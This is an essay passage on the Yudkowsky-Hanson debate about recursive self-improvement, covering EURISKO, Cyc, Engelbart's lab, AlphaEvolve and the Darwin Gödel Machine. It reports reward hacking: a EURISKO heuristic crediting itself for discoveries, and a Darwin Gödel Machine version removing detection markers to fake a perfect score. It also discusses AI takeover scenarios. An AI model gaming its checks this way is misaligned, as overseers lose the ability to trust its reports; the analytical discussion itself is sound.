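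EURISKO settled on a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly all the other finalists entered about 20 large, fast ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and 5 of the enemy's, leaving 81 against 15. After five exchanges the enemy had no ships left. Lenat's entry won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again in 1982 with a new fleet of fast, unarmoured ships.

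Much of this success came from loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat wrote that most of the findings concerned the fine details of the rules and applied little to real naval design.

Roughly every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the results himself, deleting heuristics he thought wrong and rewarding those he liked. He did this about a hundred times over the whole project. He divided the credit for the victory 60/40 between himself and the program, and added that neither could have won alone. Yudkowsky mentioned that Lenat had helped to prune the heuristics, but the scale of the help affects how much the example can show, because the process that won the tournament included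 a person who could tell good rules from bad ones.

### Chips, mathematics and the program's own code

The program also did useful work in chip design. Lenat and the Stanford engineer James Gibbons used it to look for devices that could be stacked in three dimensions. It combined basic materials, worked out how each combination would behave and checked whether that was useful. At first it worked at the level of electric charges moving through semiconductors, and it soon produced well-known components such as the transistor. Gibbons thought this level was too low, so they switched to working with conducting paths.

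A rule favouring symmetry then led to a small device that computes two logical operations, NAND and OR, at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat said the task would have been hopeless for computers of the 1980s if the rate had been one in a billion.

EURISKO did less well in mathematics. Starting from about 200 concepts, it examined another thousand in 500 hours. About 200 of these proved interesting, and 11 were valuable new heuristics. One was that if you will need the inverse of an operation even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. But none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory, which Lenat called sad. He suggested that great mathematicians had already made the easy discoveries.

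Lenat had given the program 50 heuristics for mathematics. If the 11 valuable new ones were all that those 50 could produce, each heuristic led to about 0.2 new ones, far fewer than a self-sustaining process needs. A longer run might have found more, but counting the program's general heuristics, which also contributed, would lower the ratio.

EURISKO was also less able to rewrite its own code than Yudkowsky's description suggests. Lenat had stored the program's control procedures as ordinary units so that it could rewrite them, but he reported that its attempts "always resulted in bugs". It sometimes sped up smaller pieces of its code, for example by replacing a slower test of whether two items' contents match with a quick test of whether they are the same object. Most such substitutions were useless or harmful.

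Because the program could freely edit its own code, its heuristics could also raise their scores without being useful. One new heuristic rose almost to the maximum score for usefulness. Lenat's team found that it waited for a valuable discovery and then added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program could have edited any safeguard they wrote, so they set aside a small body of code that the rest of the system could not change. This was a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense, and Lenat added it because the program worked badly without one. Another heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that the machine had written, and it was one of the first to be eliminated.

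### How it stalled, and the recovered code

In his 1983 paper, Lenat wrote that his attempts had met with more and more success and that he looked forward to the 1983 tournament. The paper does not track improvement over time, so it does not show when progress slowed or how sharply. The judgement that EURISKO stopped improving rests mainly on later events. Lenat turned to a different project in 1984, and the program never produced the growing stream of discoveries that recursion seemed likely to bring.

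For forty years nobody else could check Lenat's account of EURISKO, because he never released the code and people assumed it was lost. After his death in 2023, enthusiasts found it in an archive of Stanford's old computer files, where his password had protected it, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. The programmer seveno4 has published it in an online repository, *EURISKO*, with instructions for running it on a modern version of Lenat's programming system. The code needed almost no changes. Researchers can now measure things that Lenat only described, such as how many useful heuristics the program produces when nobody removes the bad ones each morning.

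### Insight, knowledge or representation

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO stopped improving because it lacked insight. An insight makes many problems easier at once because it captures what their good solutions have in common. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he described imaginary creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually their special cases cover nearly everything they meet, so general addition no longer gives them an advantage. A person who understands addition can handle every case. Calculus is a similar insight in physics, where the same method works for planets, springs and falling stones.

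He thought that evolution had occasionally come close. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions, could make far more kinds of protein than the cell used at first. This made every later adaptation that needed a new protein easier. But evolution still had to find each protein by trial and error, whereas someone who knows calculus can often work out an answer directly.

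Insights therefore cascade, meaning that one leads to others. Calculus made mathematical physics possible, and mathematical physics led to further insights. But insights do not cycle, because making the same discovery twice brings no further benefit. EURISKO's heuristics were like this on a small scale. Once the program had learned not to replace AND with OR, learning it again would not have helped.

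On this account, EURISKO changed itself either blindly or by simple procedures, so it searched too slowly for access to its own rules to matter. That fits the record of its attempts to change its own control code. But saying "it lacked insight" nearly restates that it stopped finding good ideas, unless one can also say where insight comes from. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had speculated about the failure while ignoring the explanation given by the man who built the program.

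Lenat thought the program stopped improving because it had too little knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote that decades of work on machine learning and automatic programming had convinced them that such systems could not scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge. People learn something new mostly by connecting it to something similar and noting the differences, so learning gets easier the more they know. A program with a few hundred facts will seldom find a close match, but one with millions might compare an infection to an invading army and turn a military tactic into a suggestion for a doctor.

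In "I Heart Cyc", a post of 1 December 2008, Hanson took Lenat's side. He wrote that the lesson of EURISKO was that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. If so, a sudden takeoff driven by a better architecture is less plausible. He still saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon, because Cyc, the project Lenat had started on this theory, had so far covered only a small part of common sense.

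But Lenat had drawn a different lesson in the 1983 paper, two years before he began Cyc. He argued that representing knowledge in a suitable way was even more necessary than discovering new heuristics. AM had worked on mathematics because its programming language, Lisp, can express many mathematical ideas in a line or two, so a small random change often produced another meaningful idea. Heuristics written in Lisp ran to a page or more, and changing them at random nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat's team changed the architecture by breaking heuristics into dozens of specialised slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful new heuristics began to appear.

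Haase rebuilt the programs and arrived at a related explanation. He argued that discovery continues only if a program can use the concepts it produces to produce more. AM broke this condition in one of its most celebrated steps. A heuristic called CANONIZE turned lists of the same length into identical lists of a single repeated symbol, and Lenat named the result "Numbers". The heuristic could not work on its own output, so it was useful only once. This explanation is more specific than a general lack of insight or knowledge, and Haase could test it by building a program without the flaw. It is also uncomfortable for both sides, because a program with plenty of knowledge and some clever rules might still stop if its results are in the wrong form.

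### What happened to Cyc

Cyc was an attempt to write common sense down by hand. Its staff entered facts too obvious to appear in encyclopedias. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported that a person-century of work had produced about a million of these entries. He hoped they would form a critical mass that would let the system gather further knowledge through language and machine learning from the mid-1990s onwards.

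So Lenat also expected a threshold, but in the amount of knowledge. If knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, each year of work should have added more than the last. A million entries in a person-century comes to 10,000 per person-year. Liu's *Cyc*, an essay on the project's history, gives totals after forty years of 30 million rules and 2,000 person-years, or 15,000 rules per person-year. Not all of that labour went into entering facts, and the two counts may not be exactly comparable. Still, a rise of a half over three decades looks nothing like a chain reaction.

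By 2016 the company behind Cyc was selling it to businesses. In one trial, Cyc flagged possible insider dealing because an organisational chart implied that two people knew each other from once sitting side by side. But MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that employees still interviewed experts and fed the results into the system. Liu puts the total cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that Cyc ever showed general intelligence.

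Some researchers value Cyc more highly. *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* (Marcus, 2023) quotes Ken Forbus of Northwestern University, who said that Cyc was the first demonstration that such hand-written representations could cover much of common sense, and that his group had used them for decades. Hanson had expected wider use. He reasoned in 2008 that if knowledge was as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's. Few did, and the systems that became most capable took their knowledge from ordinary text.

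Yudkowsky's 2008 verdict on Cyc was right, but part of his reasoning was not. He proposed replacing every English word in a supposed AI with a random symbol to see what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would be left with little beyond some counting and simple logic, because each word in Cyc was a label connected to other labels. Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action, and that scrambling every word a person speaks or hears would also leave that person unable to converse. He thought answering encyclopedia questions might turn out to be the best weak ability to start from, and that nobody could yet know.

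Language models have since borne out much of Hanson's reply. Developers first train them to predict text, which consists entirely of symbols connected to other symbols, and this training has proved a good starting point for programming, mathematics and using other software.

The same models are also evidence against a claim Lenat made in 1995. He considered the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", in which "they" means the police, but would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". He wrote that only prior knowledge of police and demonstrators could settle such questions, not statistics about which words occur together. Models trained on the statistics of text now answer them easily. Lenat was right that an AI needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but people did not have to enter the first part of it by hand.

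### How lumpy are insights?

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that the scope of insights probably follows a power law, with a few that apply very widely and a great many that apply narrowly. On this view, the narrow insights together account for much of the progress, and no project can expect to win by finding a single widely applicable one. If a few insights accounted for most progress, a project that found one could leap ahead.

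The answer still depends on how steep the power law is. Suppose there are 10,000 insights and the *n*th widest has a scope proportional to 1/*n*ᵃ. The table shows the ten widest insights' share of the total scope.

| Steepness *a* | Share of the ten widest insights |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 77% |

The world matches Hanson's description if *a* is 0.5 and is closer to Yudkowsky's if *a* is 1.5, but neither of them had an estimate of *a* for AI.

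In a 2010 post, Hanson gave a further reason to expect many small gains by comparing minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars, mostly because of how the city is organised. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover a theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to take over the world. A city works because people have got thousands of interdependent details right. Hanson thought minds were the same and improve best a little at a time.

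The comparison with cities is weaker for systems that learn. A laboratory can train many small models and compare them, while nobody can rebuild New York a hundred times to find the best plan. Researchers who change a neural network's design also don't have to restore the details by hand, because training fills them in again from the data. A redesign may therefore be practical for an AI even if it would be ruinous for a city.

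Evidence from other technologies suggests that very large jumps happen but are uncommon. In 2020 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reported that her team had found ten cases in the history of technology in which a single step brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the nuclear bomb, measured by energy released per kilogram of explosive. The team had looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the number cannot show how often an ordinary technology has one.

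In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson argued that citations are distributed among papers in much the same way across fields, and that progress in AI does not look unusually lumpy, meaning concentrated in a few large advances. Citations measure progress only indirectly, because they reflect how much attention a paper received, and a widely cited paper may have improved nothing.

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible. Their tests of the main ones on small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and a survey of other inventions added less than another tenfold.

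They then compared designs at different scales and found that most inventions helped about equally at each. The exception was the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, grew with the amount of computation. By extrapolating this trend, the researchers could account for a gain of almost 7,000 times, most of it from the transformer.

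This is good evidence that progress in AI has been lumpier than Hanson supposed, but much weaker evidence for a local takeoff. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every leading laboratory soon used it, including competitors that overtook Google for a time. The transformer's advantage was also modest at small scales and became very large only after companies had spent years buying more computers. So a broadly useful insight can arrive all at once while its benefits come slowly and are shared among competitors. To take off locally, a project would need to find such an insight, keep it secret and already have the computers to exploit it.

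### What deep learning did to both sides

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, fitted neither Yudkowsky's expectations nor Hanson's. Yudkowsky had expected someone to reach a deep understanding of intelligence and use it to write a compact, powerful program. Instead, a fairly simple learning method succeeded with a great deal of data and computing power, and nobody had to understand in detail what the resulting network had learned.

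In September 2021, in a written exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, Yudkowsky acknowledged that AI based on deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He took this as a reason for more concern, since reality had been more extreme than the part of his forecast he had felt sure of.

He also separated two ideas that the 2008 debate had tended to treat as one. The first is that there may be ranges of ability in which an AI gets much better simply because developers give it more computing power and training. The second is that beyond some level, an AI can improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He thought this level was not very far above human ability and might be below it. As an example of a mind that could probably improve itself that far, he imagined the mathematician John von Neumann with access to his own source code and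 the ability to experiment on copies of himself.

EURISKO was far below that level, so its failure is little evidence about whether the level exists. But the concession weakens the case for a takeoff that begins without warning. Gains from scale depend on chips and electricity that companies must buy, and outsiders can see those purchases. If an AI reaches Yudkowsky's threshold through scale, it will already be very capable and probably widely used, with rivals not far behind.

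Hanson can claim that knowledge mattered more than clever architecture, that several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, and that the method for building the models leaked. But he also expected developers to make progress by collecting and trading many separate pieces of knowledge. In practice, one general method learned almost everything at once, and a lab that wants a better model usually trains a new one instead of buying modules from its competitors.

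### Programs that edit code today

Two programs from 2025 returned to Lenat's idea using a language model with extensive knowledge of programming, which he lacked. Both generate variations, test them automatically and build on the best, much as EURISKO did with its fleets.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts from a program and an automatic way to score it. Language models suggest changes to the program, and a database keeps the most successful versions for further changes. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dated from 1969. It also made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%.

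AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so using it to speed up Gemini's training creates a real feedback loop, though a weak one. If every round shortened training by 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, and the researchers said each round takes months. A better Gemini might find larger savings next time, but a single 1% saving is no evidence that the gains are growing.

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to EURISKO because it edits its own program. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and check its work. The agent rewrites that software, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions that later ones can build on. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues ran it for 80 rounds. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software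 problems, and from 14% to 31% on another set of programming tasks.

Some of the improvements made the agent better at improving itself. The results were worse when the researchers kept the version that did the editing fixed, instead of letting improved versions edit their successors. But the language model and the procedure for choosing which versions to keep never changed, so the agent was learning to make better use of the same model. The final scores were similar to those of good agents designed by people, and 80 rounds on a test with a maximum score of 100% cannot show whether the gains would have kept compounding.

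These results fit Lenat's explanation better than Yudkowsky's. EURISKO could change more of itself than either modern program can, but it achieved less because it had so little knowledge to judge changes with. The modern programs draw on far more knowledge, and most of their code changes at least make sense. But that knowledge comes from a model they cannot alter, so the results don't show what would happen if a program could improve the source of its knowledge as easily as its tools.

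The Darwin Gödel Machine also repeated one of EURISKO's failures. The researchers asked it to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have run tests, and they detected false claims using special markers in its records. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. The researchers caught it because they kept a record of every change and could read the code, as Lenat's team had done with the heuristic that took credit for discoveries it hadn't made.

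## Engelbart's laboratory and the tools that improve tools

Hanson's main example was a project that the engineer Douglas Engelbart led in California in the 1960s. Engelbart's team built computer tools and then used them to build better ones. People did the work, using the tools, whereas EURISKO ran on its own for hours at a time, with Lenat correcting it in between. Hanson thought that if tools that improve tools could ever put a small group far ahead of everyone else, Engelbart's group should have had a good chance of getting there.

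### UberTool

Hanson began on 12 November 2008 with a general description of how tools improve. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. A chart of these relations would contain loops. For example, better lathes make better steam engines, and steam engines can drive lathes.

Loops like this contribute to ordinary growth. Sometimes a set of tools improves unusually fast because the loops are short and each tool greatly helps the next. Hanson called such a burst a storm of mutual improvement and said that most soon run out. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. In later summaries he names three such changes, the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. In his post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he counts at least four, because he starts with natural selection.

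He then asked readers to imagine being investors reviewing a plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that aid one another and will spend millions of dollars improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own developers more productive. When its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it will suddenly enter the market and "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

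Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as impressive as the invention of brains or farming, and he thought farming set too low a standard. He would also distrust a company that talked about its return on investment, because he thought people who expected to take over the world would behave differently.

### What the laboratory built

The next day Hanson wrote that Engelbart had come closer than anyone else he knew of to carrying out such a plan. In 1962, at the Stanford Research Institute, Engelbart wrote a long report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, which proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems. The machine would help at every step of a person's work, and the person would be trained to work with it. For example, a writer could cut and paste passages of a draft on a computer without retyping the rest. Because his team's own work consisted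 of writing, planning and programming, each improvement would help the team make the next.

The team worked on this for years and built a hypertext system, in which links connect documents. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the team's work to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw the first computer mouse shown in public, along with on-screen text editing, video conferencing and email. People later called the event the "Mother of All Demos".

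Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Bill English, who had built the first mouse to Engelbart's design, moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in 1971. Two years later Xerox had the Alto, an experimental personal computer with a mouse. The laboratory's ideas eventually reached almost everyone who uses a computer, but the laboratory never became dominant.

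Hanson granted that Engelbart had never expected to take over the world, but chose the case because the conditions looked so favourable. Engelbart had understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier than almost anyone, and saw that computer tools are unusually good at improving one another. He also knew a great deal about what those tools would look like, and he had a skilled team.

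Hanson's most important remark is that the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. If they had doubled the team's rate of progress every year, it would have been working about a thousand times faster after ten years, and people would have noticed. But Hanson had no measurement of the team's productivity, and the loss of funding does not show that the tools had stopped improving, since sponsors can end a project whose tools are still getting better.

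### Thousands of small insights

Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ideas, and that the small insights usually accumulate among a large community of people who build and use the tools. He therefore did not think Engelbart had failed for lack of key ideas, and doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped him much. In 2011 he gave the example of programming languages, which tend to improve faster when they have many users because more people help to improve them. A company like UberTool would lose this help by keeping its tools secret.

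This explains why a small group progresses slowly. Hanson explained separately why a group that does make progress seldom keeps its lead. He based that explanation on his list of the factors behind a leader's advantage, which he illustrated with makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones. The table lists the factors with a fairly clear effect.

| Factor | Effect on the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Competitors start with very different resources | Widens it |
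| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Widens it |
| A valuable resource is cheap to seize and defend | Widens it |
| Competitors spend a long time or a lot of money before anyone compares results | Widens it |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Widens it |
| Laws stop competitors from sharing information or parts | Widens it |
| Competitors need to buy inputs from one another | Narrows it |
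| Information leaks | Narrows it |
| Competitors share standards, so they can use what leaks | Narrows it |
| Governments or others prevent anyone from winning too much | Narrows it |

Some of his other factors can both widen and narrow the gaps between competitors. With more competitors, the best is further ahead of the average but closer to the second best. Companies that own shares in each other may not mind if a rival wins, which allows larger gaps, but they are also more willing to share information.

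Nearly all the narrowing factors applied to Engelbart. His team relied on other people's computers and money, he showed his best work to a thousand potential competitors, and his staff could take what they knew to another employer. UberTool planned to do the opposite. Leakage therefore explains why his laboratory didn't stay ahead, but not why its tools failed to speed up its own work.

Besides recursivity, Yudkowsky added several factors to the list. He expected larger gaps between competitors with very different designs. He also thought that competitors with similar values share more, so Engelbart would share the mouse with fellow scientists more readily than AI projects that want different futures would cooperate. And some resources can have only one owner. For example, an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs.

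### The mouse that raises IQ

On 25 November Yudkowsky gave his first answer to the Engelbart case. He wrote that a computer might give people a 10% advantage on various problems, including some in computing, but a mouse "doesn't run off and write better mice entirely on its own". People still had to do most of the work, so each improvement led to less than one further improvement, and *k* was below 1. He thought the situation might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

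He explained the difference by dividing the work behind any achievement into five levels. A change near the top of the table affects every level below it.

| Level | In human history | In a self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: whatever designs the mind | Natural selection | Programmers at first, and later the AI itself |
| Cognitive: the mind's basic procedures | The circuits of the brain | The AI's algorithms |
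| Metaknowledge: knowledge about how to find things out | Science and mathematics | The same |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | The same |
| Object: particular problems | Building a bridge | Building a bridge, or designing a better AI |

Engelbart's tools helped people with the lower levels. Cutting and pasting makes it easier to write down an argument, and hypertext makes it easier to find what others have written. Neither changes the brain that thinks of the argument. In people the top two levels are protected, but when an AI designs a better version of itself, that bottom-level design work becomes the top-level process.

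Yudkowsky gave a longer answer the following day, after reading the first part of Engelbart's report. He thought Engelbart had made the same mistake as the AI researchers of his time, who saw the words and symbols people use in thinking but overlooked the hidden processing that gives them meaning. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the effort of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, an improvement he expected to be worth 20% would be worth only 2%. Yudkowsky admitted that he was "reading heavily between the lines" of a single paper.

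He also thought Engelbart had imagined users as clever as Engelbart himself, and wrote that no software could turn an average user into an Engelbart. His contrasting example was the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people at Microsoft had a say in it, the debate lasted more than a year, and the result was a few hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

For these reasons he agreed with Hanson that a real UberTool would have failed. He imagined a company whose tools make its staff 50% more productive. The extra productivity leads to tools that add another 10%, and those lead to tools that add another 1%. The staff end up about 1.67 times as productive, which is of little use if there are a thousand times as many brains outside the company. The company would also rely on outsiders for most of its progress. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement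 in its own work speeds up its total progress by only 0.5%.

Hanson objected to the 10% figure, asking whether Yudkowsky really believed that office workers with modern computers were only 10% more productive than workers in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the improvement that goes into making further improvements. He said that some good programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor that people can use without a mouse, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

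The distinction is a good one, since a tool can be valuable without helping anyone make a better tool. But the mouse is an example that favors Yudkowsky's argument. Engelbart's team also worked on linked documents and communication between distant colleagues, and compilers and the internet have surely helped programmers more than the mouse has. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had an estimate of how much all these tools together had sped up the development of new ones. The chip industry, which uses computers to design its products, is better evidence.

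### When a group can keep its gains

Yudkowsky accepted much of what Hanson said about tools. On 27 November he wrote that the computer revolution had been full of cascades, and that people used computers to improve computers in ways that were close to cycles. Yet no person, group or country had built a lasting lead and taken over the world. Engelbart's team, like any team that buys its chips and electricity, could not improve what its suppliers made.

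Yudkowsky considered whether a one-week lead in nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom, would be decisive. A country whose machines could copy themselves from ordinary materials would no longer need suppliers, but machines might reach that point gradually. They might make 25% of their own parts, then 50%, then 90%, and at 99% they might still need one expensive computer chip from outside. If twenty-five countries were racing and sharing some of their results, perhaps none of them would ever have an overwhelming lead.

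He found this gradual outcome plausible, mainly because design and testing would remain difficult even when manufacturing was easy. He cited software, which costs almost nothing to copy but still takes millions of programmers to write. Hanson went further and denied that production generally becomes more local. Large plants are cheaper for some goods and small ones for others, and in 2008 computing was moving back from personal machines to large centres.

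Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed about ordinary tools and, to some extent, about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky made an exception for minds, because an AI might do the design work that a company otherwise needs millions of people for. Their disagreement about Engelbart therefore depends on how much of that work an AI can take over, and whether one project's AI would do so long before anyone else's.

### Is self-improvement already everywhere?

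Hanson questioned whether minds should be treated as an exception. He said that many important innovations widen the range of things people can deliberately change, and that each addition creates more ways to improve everything else. He asked why these changes did not all count as recursive.

The cities Hanson had compared with minds are also an example of such a loop. Each improvement to a city's transport, buildings or services makes the city more attractive, which raises the value of other improvements and brings in more people to make them. Hanson cited an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. By his other figures, this was about a quarter of the value of all land in developed countries, though he wrote "over 30%". Yet no city has used this feedback loop to take over the others.

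In June 2011 Hanson satirized the idea in a post called "The Betterness Explosion". It imagines someone who discovers a general theory of how to make things better, uses it to become a better theorist, improves the theory, and repeats the process until able to rule the world. Nobody worries about this, because there is little reason to think that one theory covers everything people mean by "better". Hanson suspected that "intelligence" is a similar word, a name for success at a very wide range of mental tasks that may share no common method.

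Hanson's argument is strongest in the summaries he wrote as the debate was ending. On 7 December 2008 he observed that a growing system usually has dozens of factors changing together, many of which speed one another up. Yet the total nearly always grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two factors that help each other, and ignores diminishing returns, can accelerate to infinity. For foom to actually happen, he argued, the loop between such factors would have to be much stronger than everything that slows it down.

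A small model makes the point clearer. Suppose that tools improve at a rate proportional to *S*ᵖ, where *S* is the skill of the people who make them, and that skill improves at a rate proportional to *T*^*q*, where *T* is the quality of the tools. The outcome depends on the product *pq*:

- If *pq* is below 1, both keep growing but at an ever smaller percentage rate. With *p* and *q* both 0.9, they eventually grow like the tenth power of time.
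- If *pq* is exactly 1, both grow exponentially.
- If *pq* is above 1, both become infinite in a finite time.

All three cases contain the same loop, so we can't predict which to expect from the loop alone. The model also gives Yudkowsky some support, because steady exponential growth requires an exact value, and he considered such a coincidence unlikely. Hanson could answer that economies have grown roughly exponentially for long periods, so something the simple equations leave out must be holding them near that path.

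On 10 December Hanson estimated how fast an AI would have to grow under Yudkowsky's theory. He took the world's total capacity to be about ten orders of magnitude greater than one person's, and assumed that the AI would start far below a person, so it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. That is at least 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours. For the next era of growth, Hanson himself forecast a doubling every week to every month.

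Yudkowsky corrected this reading, saying he expected people to spend some years bringing the AI up to the critical point. From there it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, with the rest of the improvement coming afterwards. His correction makes the claim easier to believe, but it also makes the AI easier for others to see coming, since the years before the critical point would be spent on ordinary research.

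In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson argues that better ways of innovating arrive in very large lumps. Innovation has gone on at a fairly steady rate through almost all of history, but each of the great bursts was so short that a single final step probably set it off, perhaps after several others had prepared the way. If he's right, a final improvement in AI might set off another burst, which is a difficulty for his argument against a fast takeoff. He was still sceptical that any particular future technology would do so, because so few past innovations had.

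#### Yudkowsky's rejoinder

Yudkowsky had answered the claim of ubiquity on 1 December, with some irritation at the people who kept telling him that humanity was already in a foom. He distinguished inventing agriculture, which feeds more professional inventors, from directly rewriting one's own source code. He thought people had to accept this distinction before they could argue about whether the two would behave alike.

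He gave the example of an AI that is asked to write a better version of the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve its memories. Unlike a human programmer doing the same job, the AI can install the new algorithm in itself. It will then have a better memory for its next job, which may be to improve another part of its own mind.

Hanson replied that one can describe any new thing as either completely new or another example of something familiar, depending on which features one emphasises. He said there were earlier cases in which growth in one area opened up further ways to grow, and the question was how similar they were to the new one. Yudkowsky thought that extrapolating from those cases was like extrapolating a bird's flight beyond the atmosphere.

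The bird illustrates a trend that fails when a condition changes, but we understand how wings work, so we know that it fails. Yudkowsky had no comparable theory of how minds improve. He could reasonably say that economic history might not apply to an AI that redesigns itself, but this removes one reason to expect moderate growth without giving a reason to expect an explosion.

In 2013 Hanson restated his position more modestly. He wrote that he knew of no natural law requiring the next acceleration in growth to resemble the last three, and that an AI's ability to change its own design would be a new factor. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth had suddenly and permanently sped up only three times. He treated this as a weak reason to doubt that one more factor would be enough to speed it up again. He added that the gains had been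 shared more equally each time, and that all three accelerations seemed to come mainly from better ways of sharing innovations.

### The debate at Jane Street

By the time Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on stage in June 2011, they had narrowed their disagreement to how much of the world those who go first in an intelligence explosion would control. Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the leaders will quickly control a much larger part of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did, and Hanson argued against it.

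In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson divided the sources of a mind's power into architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, and content, meaning its knowledge and particular skills. He thought the human brain was powerful mostly because it has so much content. He compared this to a new city built in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes than New York's. He predicted that few people would move there, because a city's architecture matters less than the millions of people already doing useful things in New York.

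Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design could not be very complicated. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, most of it probably junk, and its roughly thirty thousand genes also have to build the rest of the body. After looking at what cognitive science already understood, he offered the intuition that researchers needed about ten more major insights, and probably not a hundred. The genome's size limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be, but it reveals little about how much a brain must learn afterwards, which was Hanson's concern.

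Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about speed. Yudkowsky noted that a computer chip runs at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred. If a machine could do a brain's work a million times faster, it would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds. The 2,400 years since Socrates would take it about 21 hours (he said eight). Hanson answered that lots of people have fast computers in their basements. Speed would help all of them, so it could not explain why one basement would beat the rest. He added that computers had been around for decades without changing the economy's growth rate much. Yudkowsky agreed, but said those computers had been running spreadsheets, not anything like a human mind.

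#### Would anyone share?

Much of the debate was about how much AI projects would learn from each other's discoveries. Yudkowsky thought that AI projects in 2011 behaved more like separate species than like trading countries, since each tended to write its own code and use little of what the others had learned. He saw research as either public or proprietary, and knew of no group of firms that traded secrets with each other and hid them from everyone else. He joked that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everybody else would publish theirs.

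Hanson replied that companies leak secrets all the time, often knowingly. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley accepts that its employees will take its secrets to other companies, because it expects to learn from those companies' employees. He thought the isolation of AI projects was typical of researchers making demonstrations, and that it would end when AI became an industry. Later cars, unlike the first one, had to fit an existing system of roads, filling stations and repair shops.

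Hanson was largely right about this. AI companies now build on shared software and published designs such as the transformer, and researchers move from one company to another. Yudkowsky was right that companies would also keep some of their most valuable research secret.

Hanson described one case in which a single team might leap ahead. If engineers copied a human brain into a computer, a nearly correct copy would be useless, but a slightly better one would suddenly work as well as a person. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run many copies at once. Hanson thought computing would more likely still be expensive when the other technologies were ready. But he accepted that a sharp threshold, together with a stock of idle computers, could make a takeoff local. He objected to Yudkowsky's theory because he saw no such threshold in hand-written AI, which he expected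 to improve piece by piece.

Yudkowsky cited Carl Shulman's argument that a company whose emulations ran 10% faster than its rivals' would soon control the whole market. He also recalled a study, probably by the consulting firm McKinsey, that found that factories' productivity varied by a factor of five and that the least efficient still took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a 10% lead would not win the market in practice, but only because markets are inefficient. The factories show that one competitor can be far better than another for years without taking over, at least when both depend on people, buildings and customers that change slowly.

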